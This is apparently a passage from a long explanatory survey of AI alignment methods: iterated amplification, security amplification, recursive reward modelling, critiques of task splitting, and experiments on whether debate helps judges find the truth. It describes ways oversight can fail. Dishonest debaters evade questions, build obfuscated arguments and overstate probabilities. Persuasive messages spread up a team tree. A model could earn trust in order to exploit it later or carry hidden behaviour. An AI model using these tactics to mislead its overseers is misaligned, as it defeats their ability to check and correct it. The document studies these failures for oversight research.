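Christiano regarded a drop from ε to a multiple of ε² as the best case and thought it more likely that a vote would divide the failure rate by some constant R. Suppose the vote also costs an amount of capability Δ, while a round of amplification adds Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′. Developers can then increase capability without losing reliability if

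Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

If amplification multiplies failures by 11 and a vote halves them, each round needs about three and a half votes to offset the increase. Each vote can therefore use up at most 29 per cent of the capability that a round adds. If a vote removes only a tenth of failures, the limit falls to about 4 per cent. Christiano considered the condition plausible but "definitely not a sure thing", and warned that if voting doesn't work well, cascading failures could be fatal to the whole approach.

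The problem is less severe if the team scores the model's actions instead of demonstrating what to do. If scores range from 0 to 1 and the overseer fails 1 per cent of the time, its failures shift the average score by at most 0.01. A well-trained model would still avoid an action that the overseer scores very badly the other 99 per cent of the time.

### Security amplification

Voting doesn't help if some input makes every copy fail. Christiano called such an input an attack. For example, a clever argument might persuade an agent to sabotage its own team, and if ten copies read it, all ten may do so.

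His proposed defence is to split each question so finely that nobody reads enough of it to be vulnerable. A large team could deal with a long, manipulative document without any member reading more than a small piece. Security amplification limits what each member sees in order to protect that member, whereas Christiano and colleagues let H look at only small parts of a long design document because the whole would be too long for one person to read.

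To make this precise, Christiano needed a way to measure how complex a question is. Suppose a well-meaning person picks questions at random, using any harmless method they can think of. Let μ(Q) be the chance that they pick question Q. The complexity of Q, in bits, is

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q).

A question that comes up once in a million tries has a complexity of about 20 bits. An attack that relies on a long, unusual argument should be very unlikely to come up by chance, so its complexity should be high.

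For the defence to work, splitting a question has to produce simpler ones. Half the time, the person uses a particular method. They pick a random question, then pick at random one of the N sub-questions that would arise in answering it. For a sub-question Q′, this gives

μ(Q′) ≥ (1/2N) × Σ μ(Qᵢ),

where the sum covers every question Qᵢ that would lead to Q′. For example, someone might ask when an event happened because they want to know whether it helped cause the Great Depression, or because they want to know whether the Spanish flu caused it. With 16 sub-questions per question, 2N is 32. If 100 equally likely questions lead to the same sub-question, it is at least 100/32, or about three times, as likely as any of them and so about 1.6 bits simpler. If only ten questions lead to it, the formula doesn't guarantee that it is simpler at all. Each sub-question therefore has to leave out about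 5 bits of information about where it came from.

The team splits questions until they are too simple to split further. If the resulting questions are all simpler than the simplest attack on an individual, no member sees an attack. An attack on the team would then have to be more complex than one on an individual. Christiano hoped to repeat the process, building teams out of teams, until any remaining attack was too complex for anyone to find.

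He also estimated how thoroughly developers could test this. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds could produce about two million in a working year. If they deliberately look for attacks, they might find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would. He concluded that it would be easy to test whether 100 million (10⁸, or about 27 bits) random questions contain an attack. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful and well-briefed overseer, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. These were guesses about a person, and a model trained to imitate that person may be vulnerable to inputs that would not fool the person.

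Christiano wrote that his measure of complexity could not be the right one. His list of what the defence requires ends with the condition that the group is corrigible as long as all its members are, which is very close to step 2 of the induction. So reliability and security amplification make the members more likely to be aligned, but they don't show that aligned members form an aligned team, which Christiano called an important open question.

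### Universality

Splitting questions finely also makes some answers worse, because people can do some tasks only as a whole. Someone who has learned French from thousands of examples may translate a sentence well without being able to explain how. If no translator ever sees the entire sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds, the team may know no French and be able only to look words up in a dictionary.

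Christiano proposed accepting such losses. He imagined an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common questions, and asked whether enough copies of this overseer could still become arbitrarily smart together. If they can, the overseer is universal. The team might have to learn French again from books or speakers, but no kind of reasoning would be permanently out of its reach. If the overseer isn't universal, amplification will get stuck at some level however many copies it uses.

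If this overseer is universal, its answers would form a small core of reasoning. Developers could in principle store a billion answers in a table and produce any sophisticated behaviour with enough lookups. Christiano thought that if amplification works well, there is about a 50 per cent chance that it will use an explicit core that we understand, and the same chance that it will use a messier one learned from people. An explicit core would be much easier to analyse, so both steps of the induction would be easier to check.

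Universality can also mean that the team knows whatever its parts know, which matters for alignment as well as capability. One copy in the transit tree might realise that two forecasts count the same passengers twice, but the copies above it might never ask about that. Every copy would have been honest, but the team would still recommend a plan that one copy knew was based on an error.

The team also needs this knowledge to oversee the next model. If Xₙ₊₁ has learned to translate whole sentences and the team can only look up words, the team may not notice a subtle change in meaning. Security amplification is therefore in tension with universality, because smaller pieces protect the team's members from manipulation but may leave the team unable to understand what it has to judge.

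### Whether errors accumulate

A related method, recursive reward modelling, also relies on induction. A user gives feedback on an agent's results, a model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains on the predictions. The user trains the first agent, A₁, without help, and then uses each agent Aₖ₋₁ to help evaluate the work of the next one, Aₖ. To train an agent to write a fantasy novel, for example, the user might rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is easier than writing the novel.

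Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, consider recursive reward modeling a form of iterated amplification. They argue, by analogy with induction, that the whole series of agents is aligned if each use of the method produces an aligned agent and there is a limit on how far errors can build up. They leave open whether there is such a limit. An assistant's small mistakes might lead to larger ones in the next agent, or training might correct them.

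A simple model shows how much depends on the answer. Let eₙ be the error in the aims of the nth agent. Each round passes on a multiple a of the previous error and adds a new error d:

eₙ = a·eₙ₋₁ + d.

Suppose d is 1 and the first agent's error is small. If each round corrects a fifth of the old error, a is 0.8, and the error never rises above d/(1 − a) = 5. If nothing corrects old errors, a is 1, and the error reaches about 100 after 100 rounds. If each round makes the old error 10 per cent worse, a is 1.1, and the error reaches about 138,000 after 100 rounds. Christiano's argument about corrigibility amounts to the claim that a is below 1 as long as the error is small enough for the agent to remain corrigible.

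Leike and colleagues suggest reducing errors by using groups of agents and by training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. This works only for errors that some agent can notice. They also note that the assistants together have to cover every aspect of the result, because the next agent may change any neglected aspect arbitrarily. If nobody checks whether a novel's ending follows from its plot, the ending may make no sense even if the novel gets good marks for grammar and character. Leike and colleagues propose that one agent could list what to check and another could look for omissions. In their example the second agent is weaker than the first, so it may miss the same things.

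## Objections: aligned parts and a misaligned whole

In step 2 of his induction, Christiano claims that a team of aligned agents is aligned. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this doesn't follow, and Christiano answered him point by point. Later critics have argued that hard problems don't split well enough for such teams to be useful, that a team may mislead itself when it looks for the best answer, and that alignment failures may pass from one model to the next.

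### Good intentions and work that nobody understands

Yudkowsky's objection runs as follows:

1. An agent's good intentions can affect only what the agent understands.
2. A large team can carry out a computation that none of its members understands.
3. The members' good intentions therefore need not affect what the team produces.

Yudkowsky compared the team to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The room as a whole can hold a conversation in Chinese, and it could even order a meal without the person inside choosing the dish. Christiano had described the full tree to him as people who each live for one day and pass messages around without knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

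Suppose each copy in the transit tree receives two numbers, multiplies them and passes on the result. Together the copies could be running a program that picks the design most profitable for one builder. Each copy would do its arithmetic honestly, and none could tell what the program was doing. Yudkowsky added that letting the copies break the rules at their own discretion wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know when to do it. Hubinger's proofs about HCH also rely on copies jointly running a program in this way. Researchers have also found that harmless partial answers can add up to a harmful whole, for instance when someone splits a dangerous request into innocent-looking questions.

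Christiano replied that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures in a system, and that he had never argued that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned." He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding harmful optimisation, and repeat. For example, adding up the costs of 1,000 stations may be too much for one person to follow, but nothing in the process favours a bad result. By contrast, a program that tries a million designs and keeps whichever one the evaluators like best may find a design that fools them.

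Christiano accepted that aligned agents can carry out misaligned optimisation together, and that amplification works only if it can increase capability without causing such optimisation. Step 2 therefore fails as a general rule, as Yudkowsky objected. The induction needs a further premise, that the team avoids harmful optimisation, and it is unclear how much useful work a team can do under that restriction. Christiano thought their underlying disagreement was about how far thinking can be split up, and he hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results.

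### Problems that may not split

Yudkowsky proposed a test case in which each agent works for a single day, starts out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the end of the day. He asked how a team of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without ever writing out the full table of curvatures. The team had to do this without the agents merely acting as parts of a machine that understood calculus when they did not. Christiano thought a team could do things that looked even harder to him, but said he couldn't run this test because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time.

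Yudkowsky also pointed out that repetition alone doesn't make a system better. Suppose a network plays slightly better Go the longer it runs, but stops improving after a while. Developers could train a second network to match the first one's best play immediately, and then run the second one for longer. They would gain very little, because nothing in the process checks who won. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He believed that people would eventually reach good enough answers, even if each person worked only briefly.

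In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth made a broader case against splitting problems, in a piece that he described as deliberately one-sided. His argument comes to this:

1. Splitting a problem works only if people can do one part without knowing much about the others.
2. Many hard problems have no such parts, or nobody knows how to find them in advance.
3. A general method for aligning AI would have to split nearly every problem it met, then split the parts, and one part that doesn't split could spoil the result.

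If each split has a 99 per cent chance of working and an answer depends on 300 of them, all of them work only about 5 per cent of the time.

Wentworth took most of his evidence from ordinary work. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows contract law. Both want a good contract, but he expected them to write a worse one than an owner who was also a lawyer. He said he had seen the same thing with product designers and programmers. He also cited early experiments by Ought in which people working in short turns made little progress together.

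A reader who had worked on engineering teams argued that ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with overlapping knowledge of the whole. The best solution to a laser problem is sometimes to change an algorithm, or to realise that the customer needs something slightly different. The reader expected the project to collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

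Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that an amplified team differs from a company in several ways:

- **Shared aims.** People in a bureaucracy often don't share its goals, whereas the copies would all be trying to do the task.
- **Cheap preparation.** Developers can teach one model an elaborate way of working together and then copy it, but a company has to train every employee.
- **Size.** If each agent asks two sub-questions, 100 rounds of training approximate a team of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 10³⁰, which could use methods that no human organisation can.

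Wentworth accepted the point about preparation and thought researchers should test it on people. He was unconvinced by the point about size, since in his experience bureaucracies get worse as they grow.

Wei Dai took Shah's side on shared aims. In the standard economic models Dai had studied, most of the inefficiency in organisations comes from people wanting different things, so most of it should disappear if they all wanted the same thing. Wentworth answered that the start-ups he had worked for, with about 20 people each, had few selfish employees but plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant described a shared house during the pandemic, where the residents trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. They saved most of that time by charging each resident a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. The price helped because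 nobody could easily tell how much an outing mattered to someone else.

The comparison with companies is therefore weaker than Wentworth first suggested, but it still holds. Identical copies with one aim would have no office politics, but each would still have to find out what the others know. Giving each copy more time would reduce this problem. In the extreme case, a group can always match its best member if it has as long to work, because that member could do the whole job alone. But Christiano wanted short tasks because developers need many training examples, and one that takes a month costs about twenty times as much as one that takes a day.

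Another reader noted that the assistants also improve with each round, so a later team may be able to solve a problem that an earlier one couldn't. This helps only if the earlier team learned something useful from its attempt. We can't tell from this argument how common unsplittable problems are, and occasional success with a well-chosen problem wouldn't resolve Wentworth's concern about the worst ones.

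### Ramanujan and the height of the Eiffel Tower

Insight might be the hardest kind of thinking to split into smaller tasks. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and mathematicians have since proved almost all of them correct. He often could not explain where they came from. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu imagined an AI theorem-prover that reasoned as he did. If HCH is universal, it has to know whatever the prover knows. Zhu thought step-by-step reasoning could check Ramanujan's results, but saw no reason to believe it could reproduce the intuitions behind them.

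One of Zhu's examples was a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The task is to find n and a house x such that the house numbers to the left of x add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan said that as soon as he heard the problem, he knew the answer was a continued fraction, and then the right one came to mind.

A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* thought that stories like this exaggerate the mystery. The two equal totals and x itself add up to the sum of all the house numbers, which gives

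x² = n(n + 1)/2.

Multiplying by 8 and adding 1 turns this into

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

This is a case of Pell's equation, and a standard method solves it with the continued fraction for √2. Its approximations include 3/2, 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408. The last gives 2n + 1 = 577 and 2x = 408, so n is 288 and x is 204. The commenter thought an experienced mathematician could spot Pell's equation within a minute and would then immediately think of continued fractions. On this view, anyone who can imitate today's best mathematicians should be able to imitate Ramanujan.

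The derivation shows that someone can break this insight into small steps in hindsight, but not that a team would have found those steps without someone who already knew Pell's equation well. The commenter's point supports HCH only if the person at each node is a mathematician of that standard, but Yudkowsky had understood that the first agents in amplification would be less capable than an average person.

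In a comment on Zhu's post, Wei Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the theorem-prover, work out why its methods succeed and then reason in the same way. He thought HCH could plausibly do this, but that it might take a very large amount of computation. Christiano had assumed that if HCH could simulate a computation with a budget of N, it could learn all the knowledge the computation contains with a budget of kN, for some small k. If k is 10, a computation of a million steps would take ten million steps to understand. If the number of steps needed instead grew with the square of N, it would take a trillion. Dai suggested that for some purposes the team could treat any computation it can't understand within kN steps as suspect. Like the debate protocols that reject sensitive arguments, this would be safer, but the team would have to give up some correct answers.

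A later reply to Dai reduced what the team has to understand, since the team may rely on an intuition simply because it works. If the prover's hunches have agreed with every proof so far, the team can reasonably trust a similar hunch that it can't prove. The difficulty comes when the prover knows something that its record doesn't reveal. In the worst case, the prover gives true answers to earn trust that it plans to exploit later. To guard against this, the team has to find out what the prover is trying to do, even if the team never learns to produce theorems the way the prover does. The reply described this part of the theory as still very fuzzy.

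Christiano made a larger concession in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI research podcast. He said that the question "What is the height of the Eiffel Tower?" doesn't break down into simpler questions, because somebody has to go and look. Training builds a huge number of such facts into a neural network. People could in principle go through all the training data and draw their own conclusions, but amplification needs sub-tasks that the trained model can also do. A model that can state the tower's height may not be able to look it up.

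Christiano told Filan that he now usually thought of task splitting as paired with imitative generalisation, a separate search for knowledge. Training would produce a reference manual instead of a model that answers questions. People would use the manual to make predictions, and developers would adjust it until those predictions were as good as possible. People could then split harder questions into parts they could answer with its help. Christiano thought the method was hopeless if the manual had to be written as ordinary text, because nobody could search through possible texts as efficiently as training searches through neural networks.

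He also thought that how well a task can be split sets a rough upper limit on what amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling can achieve. So the objection applies to debate too, since an honest debater also needs small claims to offer the judge.

### Searching for the most convincing answer

Search is one kind of work that splits easily. Christiano told Filan that if people can recognise a good answer, a large enough team can find one by having many members make attempts until one succeeds. The same ease leads to another objection:

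1. A team that searches keeps the answer its members find most convincing.
2. Some bad answers are more convincing to them than any good one.
3. The more answers the team considers, the more likely it is to find one of these bad answers and choose it.

Suppose that one candidate answer in a million is bad but convincing. A person who compares 1,000 candidates has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one. The chance is 63 per cent for a team that compares a million, and almost 100 per cent for a team that compares ten million. If each person asks ten sub-questions, a tree has a million people six levels below the top. Voting doesn't help, because the bad answer convinces every copy.

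A team can cause harm even if none of its members intends to. Wentworth described how a person far down the tree might ignore the assigned question and send up a message saying that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. Others pass the message on if they find it compelling, whether or not it is true. If people forward 90 per cent of such messages but only 10 per cent of ordinary remarks, then after five levels 59 per cent of the urgent messages reach the top, compared with 1 in 100,000 of the ordinary remarks. With enough people writing messages, the ones that reach the top will be those that spread best. Yudkowsky worried about a stronger version, in which the team as a whole searches for whatever its members will approve of. He expected a search much smarter than the members to find ways to manipulate them.

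Tests against reality would weed out some of these answers. When one participant asked whether people with a laboratory would do better, since they could check many of their claims by experiment, Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic. He also expected copies of himself to watch out for messages that spread too easily, but added that most people probably think this about themselves and are wrong. For some questions, the team can't run a test in time. If a transit plan fails only after ten years, people may have to judge it beforehand solely by how persuasive it is.

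In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in 2021, a questioner raised a related worry with Christiano. The people in the tree might care more about their own values than about the assigned task, and might deceive the person asking, perhaps for that person's own good. Christiano did not think this was a major problem. In practice, he said, H would be a process in which contractors answer questions, discuss difficult cases and have others check their work, and no single person would make many decisions about values. He thought the important question was whether reading outputs that machine learning has heavily optimised could lead H to behave badly.

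A debate judge also picks the more convincing case, but each debater faces an opponent who searches just as hard for a rebuttal. A team could copy this by asking some members to attack each promising answer. The team can search safely if honest criticism reliably exposes bad answers, which debate also requires. Both methods can fail if the critics can't find the flaw, as with an obfuscated argument.

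This gives a concrete reason for Christiano's guess that amplification and debate will either both work or both fail. The link is incomplete, because a team that refuses to search for convincing answers could remain safe even if dishonest debaters usually win. But that team would lose one of the easiest ways to turn many copies into greater capability.

### Whether a successor can be better aligned than its overseer

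Even if the team avoids all these problems, the next model still has to learn from it. Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to test whether the program solves the cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals. If training rewards only the solution, the program may also have hidden behavior beyond solving the cube.

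An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have no hidden properties that the person lacked, and Yudkowsky found this the most interesting part of amplification. But imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats a past Go master than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from the master's own. He concluded that a system able to imitate people exactly would already be dangerously powerful, and that developers would need some other way to align it first.

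Christiano agreed that his method couldn't rely on exact imitation. He planned to use a smarter overseer that could look inside the model and notice harmful side effects, along with techniques for finding situations in which the model might behave badly. He said that if either turned out to be impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed. Yudkowsky's concern about the start of the process remains even if copies of each model oversee the next one, because producing even a weak aligned model might require a powerful learning method that could give it aims of its own.

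Under Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to AI safety, developers could similarly use "the previous generation of AI (that has already been aligned)" as the judge when aligning a new system. One critic, in an online exchange with a researcher who had worked on the approach, objected that no current model is fully aligned, that a judge can at best make a new model as well aligned as itself, and that some alignment will probably be lost at each step. The critic also cited Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people or machines optimise for it.

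The researcher replied that alignment could improve or worsen. It could improve because a more capable model is better at finding the inputs on which a model would misbehave, so developers can train its successor on a wider range of situations. The researcher also asked which measure the critic thought training would distort. The critic answered more generally that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training models on people's ratings, was already failing. The critic said it made bad behaviour less likely, but users could still get around it, and it did not make a model care about what people intended. The researcher thought the method worked on current models. The critic called this the real disagreement, and they did not resolve it.

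The critic's claim that a judge sets an upper limit is too strong. A successor can improve on the failures that its overseer recognises, although it is likely to inherit the others. Suppose an overseer sometimes lies about costs when a question has an unusual format, but recognises such lies when it sees them. It could write 10,000 oddly formatted questions, find 50 on which the successor lies, and help train those lies away. The successor would then be more honest than its overseer. But if the overseer sincerely regards flattering cost estimates as honest, it will approve them in every format, and more testing will only make the successor give them more consistently.

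The earlier formula for errors also allows alignment to either improve or worsen. If errors settle at 5, an overseer with an error of 20 produces a successor with an error of 17, but an overseer with an error of 2 produces one with 2.6. Repeated rounds would therefore improve a badly aligned model but make a well-aligned one worse. Whether an error of 5 is safe depends on what the remaining errors are, particularly whether a capable model could use them to deceive the next judge.

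## Experiments on whether debate helps a judge find the truth

Debate and teams that search for good answers both need honest criticism to expose bad ones. Researchers can test whether honest criticism does this by showing people or models a debate on a question with a known answer and recording which side they pick. In the experiments described here, the debaters are people, or existing models instructed to argue for one side, and nobody trains them on the verdicts. These experiments can show how judges respond to reasonably good arguments on both sides, but they reveal little about the arguments a model would find if it had learned what wins from thousands of verdicts.

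A judge who picks the right answer after a debate may have known it beforehand, so researchers need a baseline. Some use the judge's answer before hearing any argument. The most common baseline is consultancy, in which a single consultant argues unopposed for an answer, right or wrong. In most versions the researchers assign the answer at random, so about half the consultants argue for a false one. Consultancy resembles ordinary training on human ratings, where a person scores a model's answer after hearing from that model alone.

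### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

In 2019 Barnes and colleagues ran debates with people in every role. The debaters understood physics well and argued over puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. At first they exchanged short free-form statements, and workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk picked the winner.

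The workers rushed, so the team switched to intelligent, motivated judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one. Dishonest debaters had several ways to avoid defeat. When an honest debater asked whether varying the density of an iceberg would change the answer, the opponent pretended not to understand and asked a different question. The team changed the rules to stop each tactic, as Barnes and Christiano later described:

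| Tactic of the dishonest debater | Rule that the team added |
|---|---|
| Evading questions and steering away from weak points | Each round concerns one disputed claim, and the last round decides the debate |
| Making true claims that together suggest a false conclusion | Debaters may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Changing the meaning of a phrase | Opponents may cross-examine a saved copy |
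| Returning to the same question again and again | Choosing the next topic costs a debater a small part of its score |
| Overstating probabilities | Scores reward accurate probabilities |

To see why the last rule matters, suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. The honest debater says so, and the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. If the judge rewards whoever was closer, the dishonest debater wins 98 per cent of the time. If the score is instead based on the logarithm of the stated probability, the dishonest debater scores ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, more than the honest one when the claim is true, and ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, less when it is false. Exaggerating therefore lowers the expected score by about 0.09.

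A dishonest debater also had an advantage when it was the first to choose how to break down a problem, because true statements can lead to a false answer if the judge accepts a misleading breakdown. Under the later rules, both debaters presented their cases at the same time, and each could attack the other's. The team also let the dishonest debater choose which dispute to pursue, so the rules had to work under unfavourable conditions.

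None of these changes stopped obfuscated arguments, which the team could construct for every physics question it was studying. The debates are good evidence that a skilled liar can defeat a careful judge under loose rules, but weaker evidence that the later rules work, because the team tested those mostly on its own members.

### Stories that the judge cannot read

Later researchers often gave debaters a text hidden from the judge, in place of expert knowledge. The QuALITY data set contains questions about stories that take 20 to 45 minutes to read. In the usual set-up, the debaters have the whole story, while the judge sees only the passages they quote. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported early experiments in which debates of one or two turns did not help people answer these questions.

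*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used longer debates and gave its judges much more practice. The researchers hired members of New York University's debating team, who came in for several hours a week over several months. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about this and related work, Bowman (2023) put the judges' accuracy late in the study at about 84 per cent, about 10 percentage points higher than with consultancy. The debates were also only 68 per cent as long as the consultancies, in which judges had to ask many more questions to find what the consultant had left out.

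Bowman called the 84 per cent both reassuring and worrying. Even after months of practice, judges confidently chose the wrong answer to 6 or 7 per cent of the questions.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that people judging these debates reached up to 88 per cent accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This is encouraging because both sides became more persuasive, and the extra skill helped true answers more than false ones.

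However, hiding the story from the judge makes the honest debater's job easier, because the debater can quote a passage that settles the question and gives the judge information that reasoning alone could not. Bowman also pointed out that a long enough debate ends up quoting the whole story, so the judge can ignore the debaters and read it.

### Code and logic problems with nothing hidden

Zachary Kenton and colleagues removed this advantage in some of their 2024 experiments, in which weaker models judged stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks. When no text was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer the question directly.

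Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a condition that predicts whether debate helps the judge. In their debates, a strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic, which is a copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. The judge, a weaker model, sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2.

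Plain accuracy would flatter a judge who approves everything. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, such a judge is right 75 per cent of the time. Elasky and colleagues instead calculated an F1 score for each verdict:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

The judge who approves everything scores 0.86 on correct solutions and zero on incorrect ones, for an average of 0.43. The next table shows gains in this average, in percentage points.

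| Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Debate's gain over consultancy | Judge's checking rate, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B (code) | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 (logic) | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B (code) | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
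| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairs and made no measurable difference to the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues regard as the safer estimate. Most of the benefit came from rejecting bad solutions. In the three pairs that gained, the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected about as many correct ones as before. In training, approving bad work is worse than rejecting good work, because it teaches a model that the flaw is acceptable.

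In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The checking rate in the final column is the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself. The two unsuccessful judges checked less once a critic had spoken and tended to summarise the disagreement instead. Their critics were also no better than the judges at spotting errors, so the judges had little to gain from them.

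Both conditions held for three pairs and failed for two, so the results can't separate their effects. Elasky and colleagues call the pattern a hypothesis. A general measure of ability is too crude to predict which pairs gain. The first Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair both have a gap of about 9 points in problems solved, but only the Qwen pair gained.

A single critique also worked as well as a full debate. Among the successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals 94 to 99 per cent of the time, and their scores came within three points of the critic's own. So most of the benefit came from a second opinion by a better-informed model that had no assigned side and no incentive to mislead. The experiment therefore shows that weak judges can use honest criticism, but not whether they could resist a critic that was trying to mislead them.

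### People with strong opinions

Rahman and colleagues did assign one debater to the false side. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, for instance about how well cloth masks work compared with surgical ones. Two GPT-4o debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They could cite scientific sources, and the judge could question them. In the consultancy version, a single GPT-4o argued for an assigned answer.

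Across 448 sessions, accuracy rose from 63.2 per cent before a debate to 70.1 per cent after it. In an equal number of consultancy sessions, it fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. People with mainstream views did 15 points better with debate than with consultancy. Sceptics did about 5 points better, which could be due to chance. The difference between these two benefits was not statistically significant either, so the study doesn't establish that debate works less well for sceptics. Most participants judged several claims, so the 448 sessions provide less information than sessions with 448 different people would.

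In the study's consultancy sessions, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant about 84 per cent of the time when the consultant was right and 63 per cent when the consultant was wrong. In the debates, the side with the right answer won 70 per cent of the time and the other side 30 per cent. Arguing for the truth therefore raised the chance of winning by about 21 percentage points in consultancy and 40 in debate. Training a model on such verdicts would reward honesty almost twice as strongly under debate, but it would still reward false answers in three debates out of ten.

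Debate also made people's confidence more accurate than consultancy did. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). The debate score is only slightly better than the 0.25 someone would get by always saying 50 per cent.

### People who know little about the topic

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological topics on which most people would have weak beliefs, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three short turns. In one debate, the judge had to decide whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research and lost interest. The honest debater cited Concorde's commercial flights. The dishonest debater replied that nobody had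 built a reliable supersonic aircraft for commercial use, and that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. The researchers told participants not to look anything up, so a participant who had never heard of Concorde could only compare two confident statements.

The study collected 507 human judgments in five experiments. Its main result comes from one in which 92 people answered a question, read a debate about it and answered again. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, with 19 people switching to the right answer and four to the wrong one. Among 80 people who talked to a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, with 16 switching to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Their average confidence still rose by 16 points, compared with 10 points for people who read a debate.

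The improvement under debate is statistically significant, but the evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker. Accuracy changed by 19 points more under debate than under consultancy, but about 10 of those points come from the debate group's lower starting accuracy. The rest is the difference between final accuracies of 57.6 and 48.8 per cent, which could easily be due to chance in groups this small. If all 92 people who read the debate had answered by tossing a coin, they would have reached at least 57.6 per cent about one time in eleven.

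Carro and colleagues also asked people about their general belief on the topic, for instance whether supersonic aircraft exist at all. Accuracy among those who began with the false general belief rose from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent, but most of them still ended with the wrong answer. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic, and 58.4 per cent of them were right. Carro and colleagues take this to suggest that what people learn from a debate carries over to related questions, but the estimate is too imprecise to show it.

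People who had read a debate and said they were at least 75 per cent confident in their verdict were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for everyone who had read one. Developers could use only the confident verdicts as a training signal, but they would have to discard many others.

### Models as judges

The same debates had very mixed effects on model judges, even when the researchers gave them no instructions about what to believe:

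| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. The models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so the better ones had little room to improve. They could still lose accuracy if a clever argument led them to change a correct answer.

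To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold a true or false general belief about the topic. After a consultancy, Claude Sonnet 4 moved away from its belief, as we would expect if it tended to go along with its only adviser. Its accuracy fell from 92 to 75 per cent when the belief was true and rose from 11 to 21 per cent when the belief was false. After a debate, where it could side with whichever of the two advisers agreed with it, it moved slightly further towards its belief.

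By contrast, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent when it started from a false belief. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the models both to answer from an assigned perspective and to change their answers if they met strong reasons. A model that did not change its answer may have given more weight to the first instruction.

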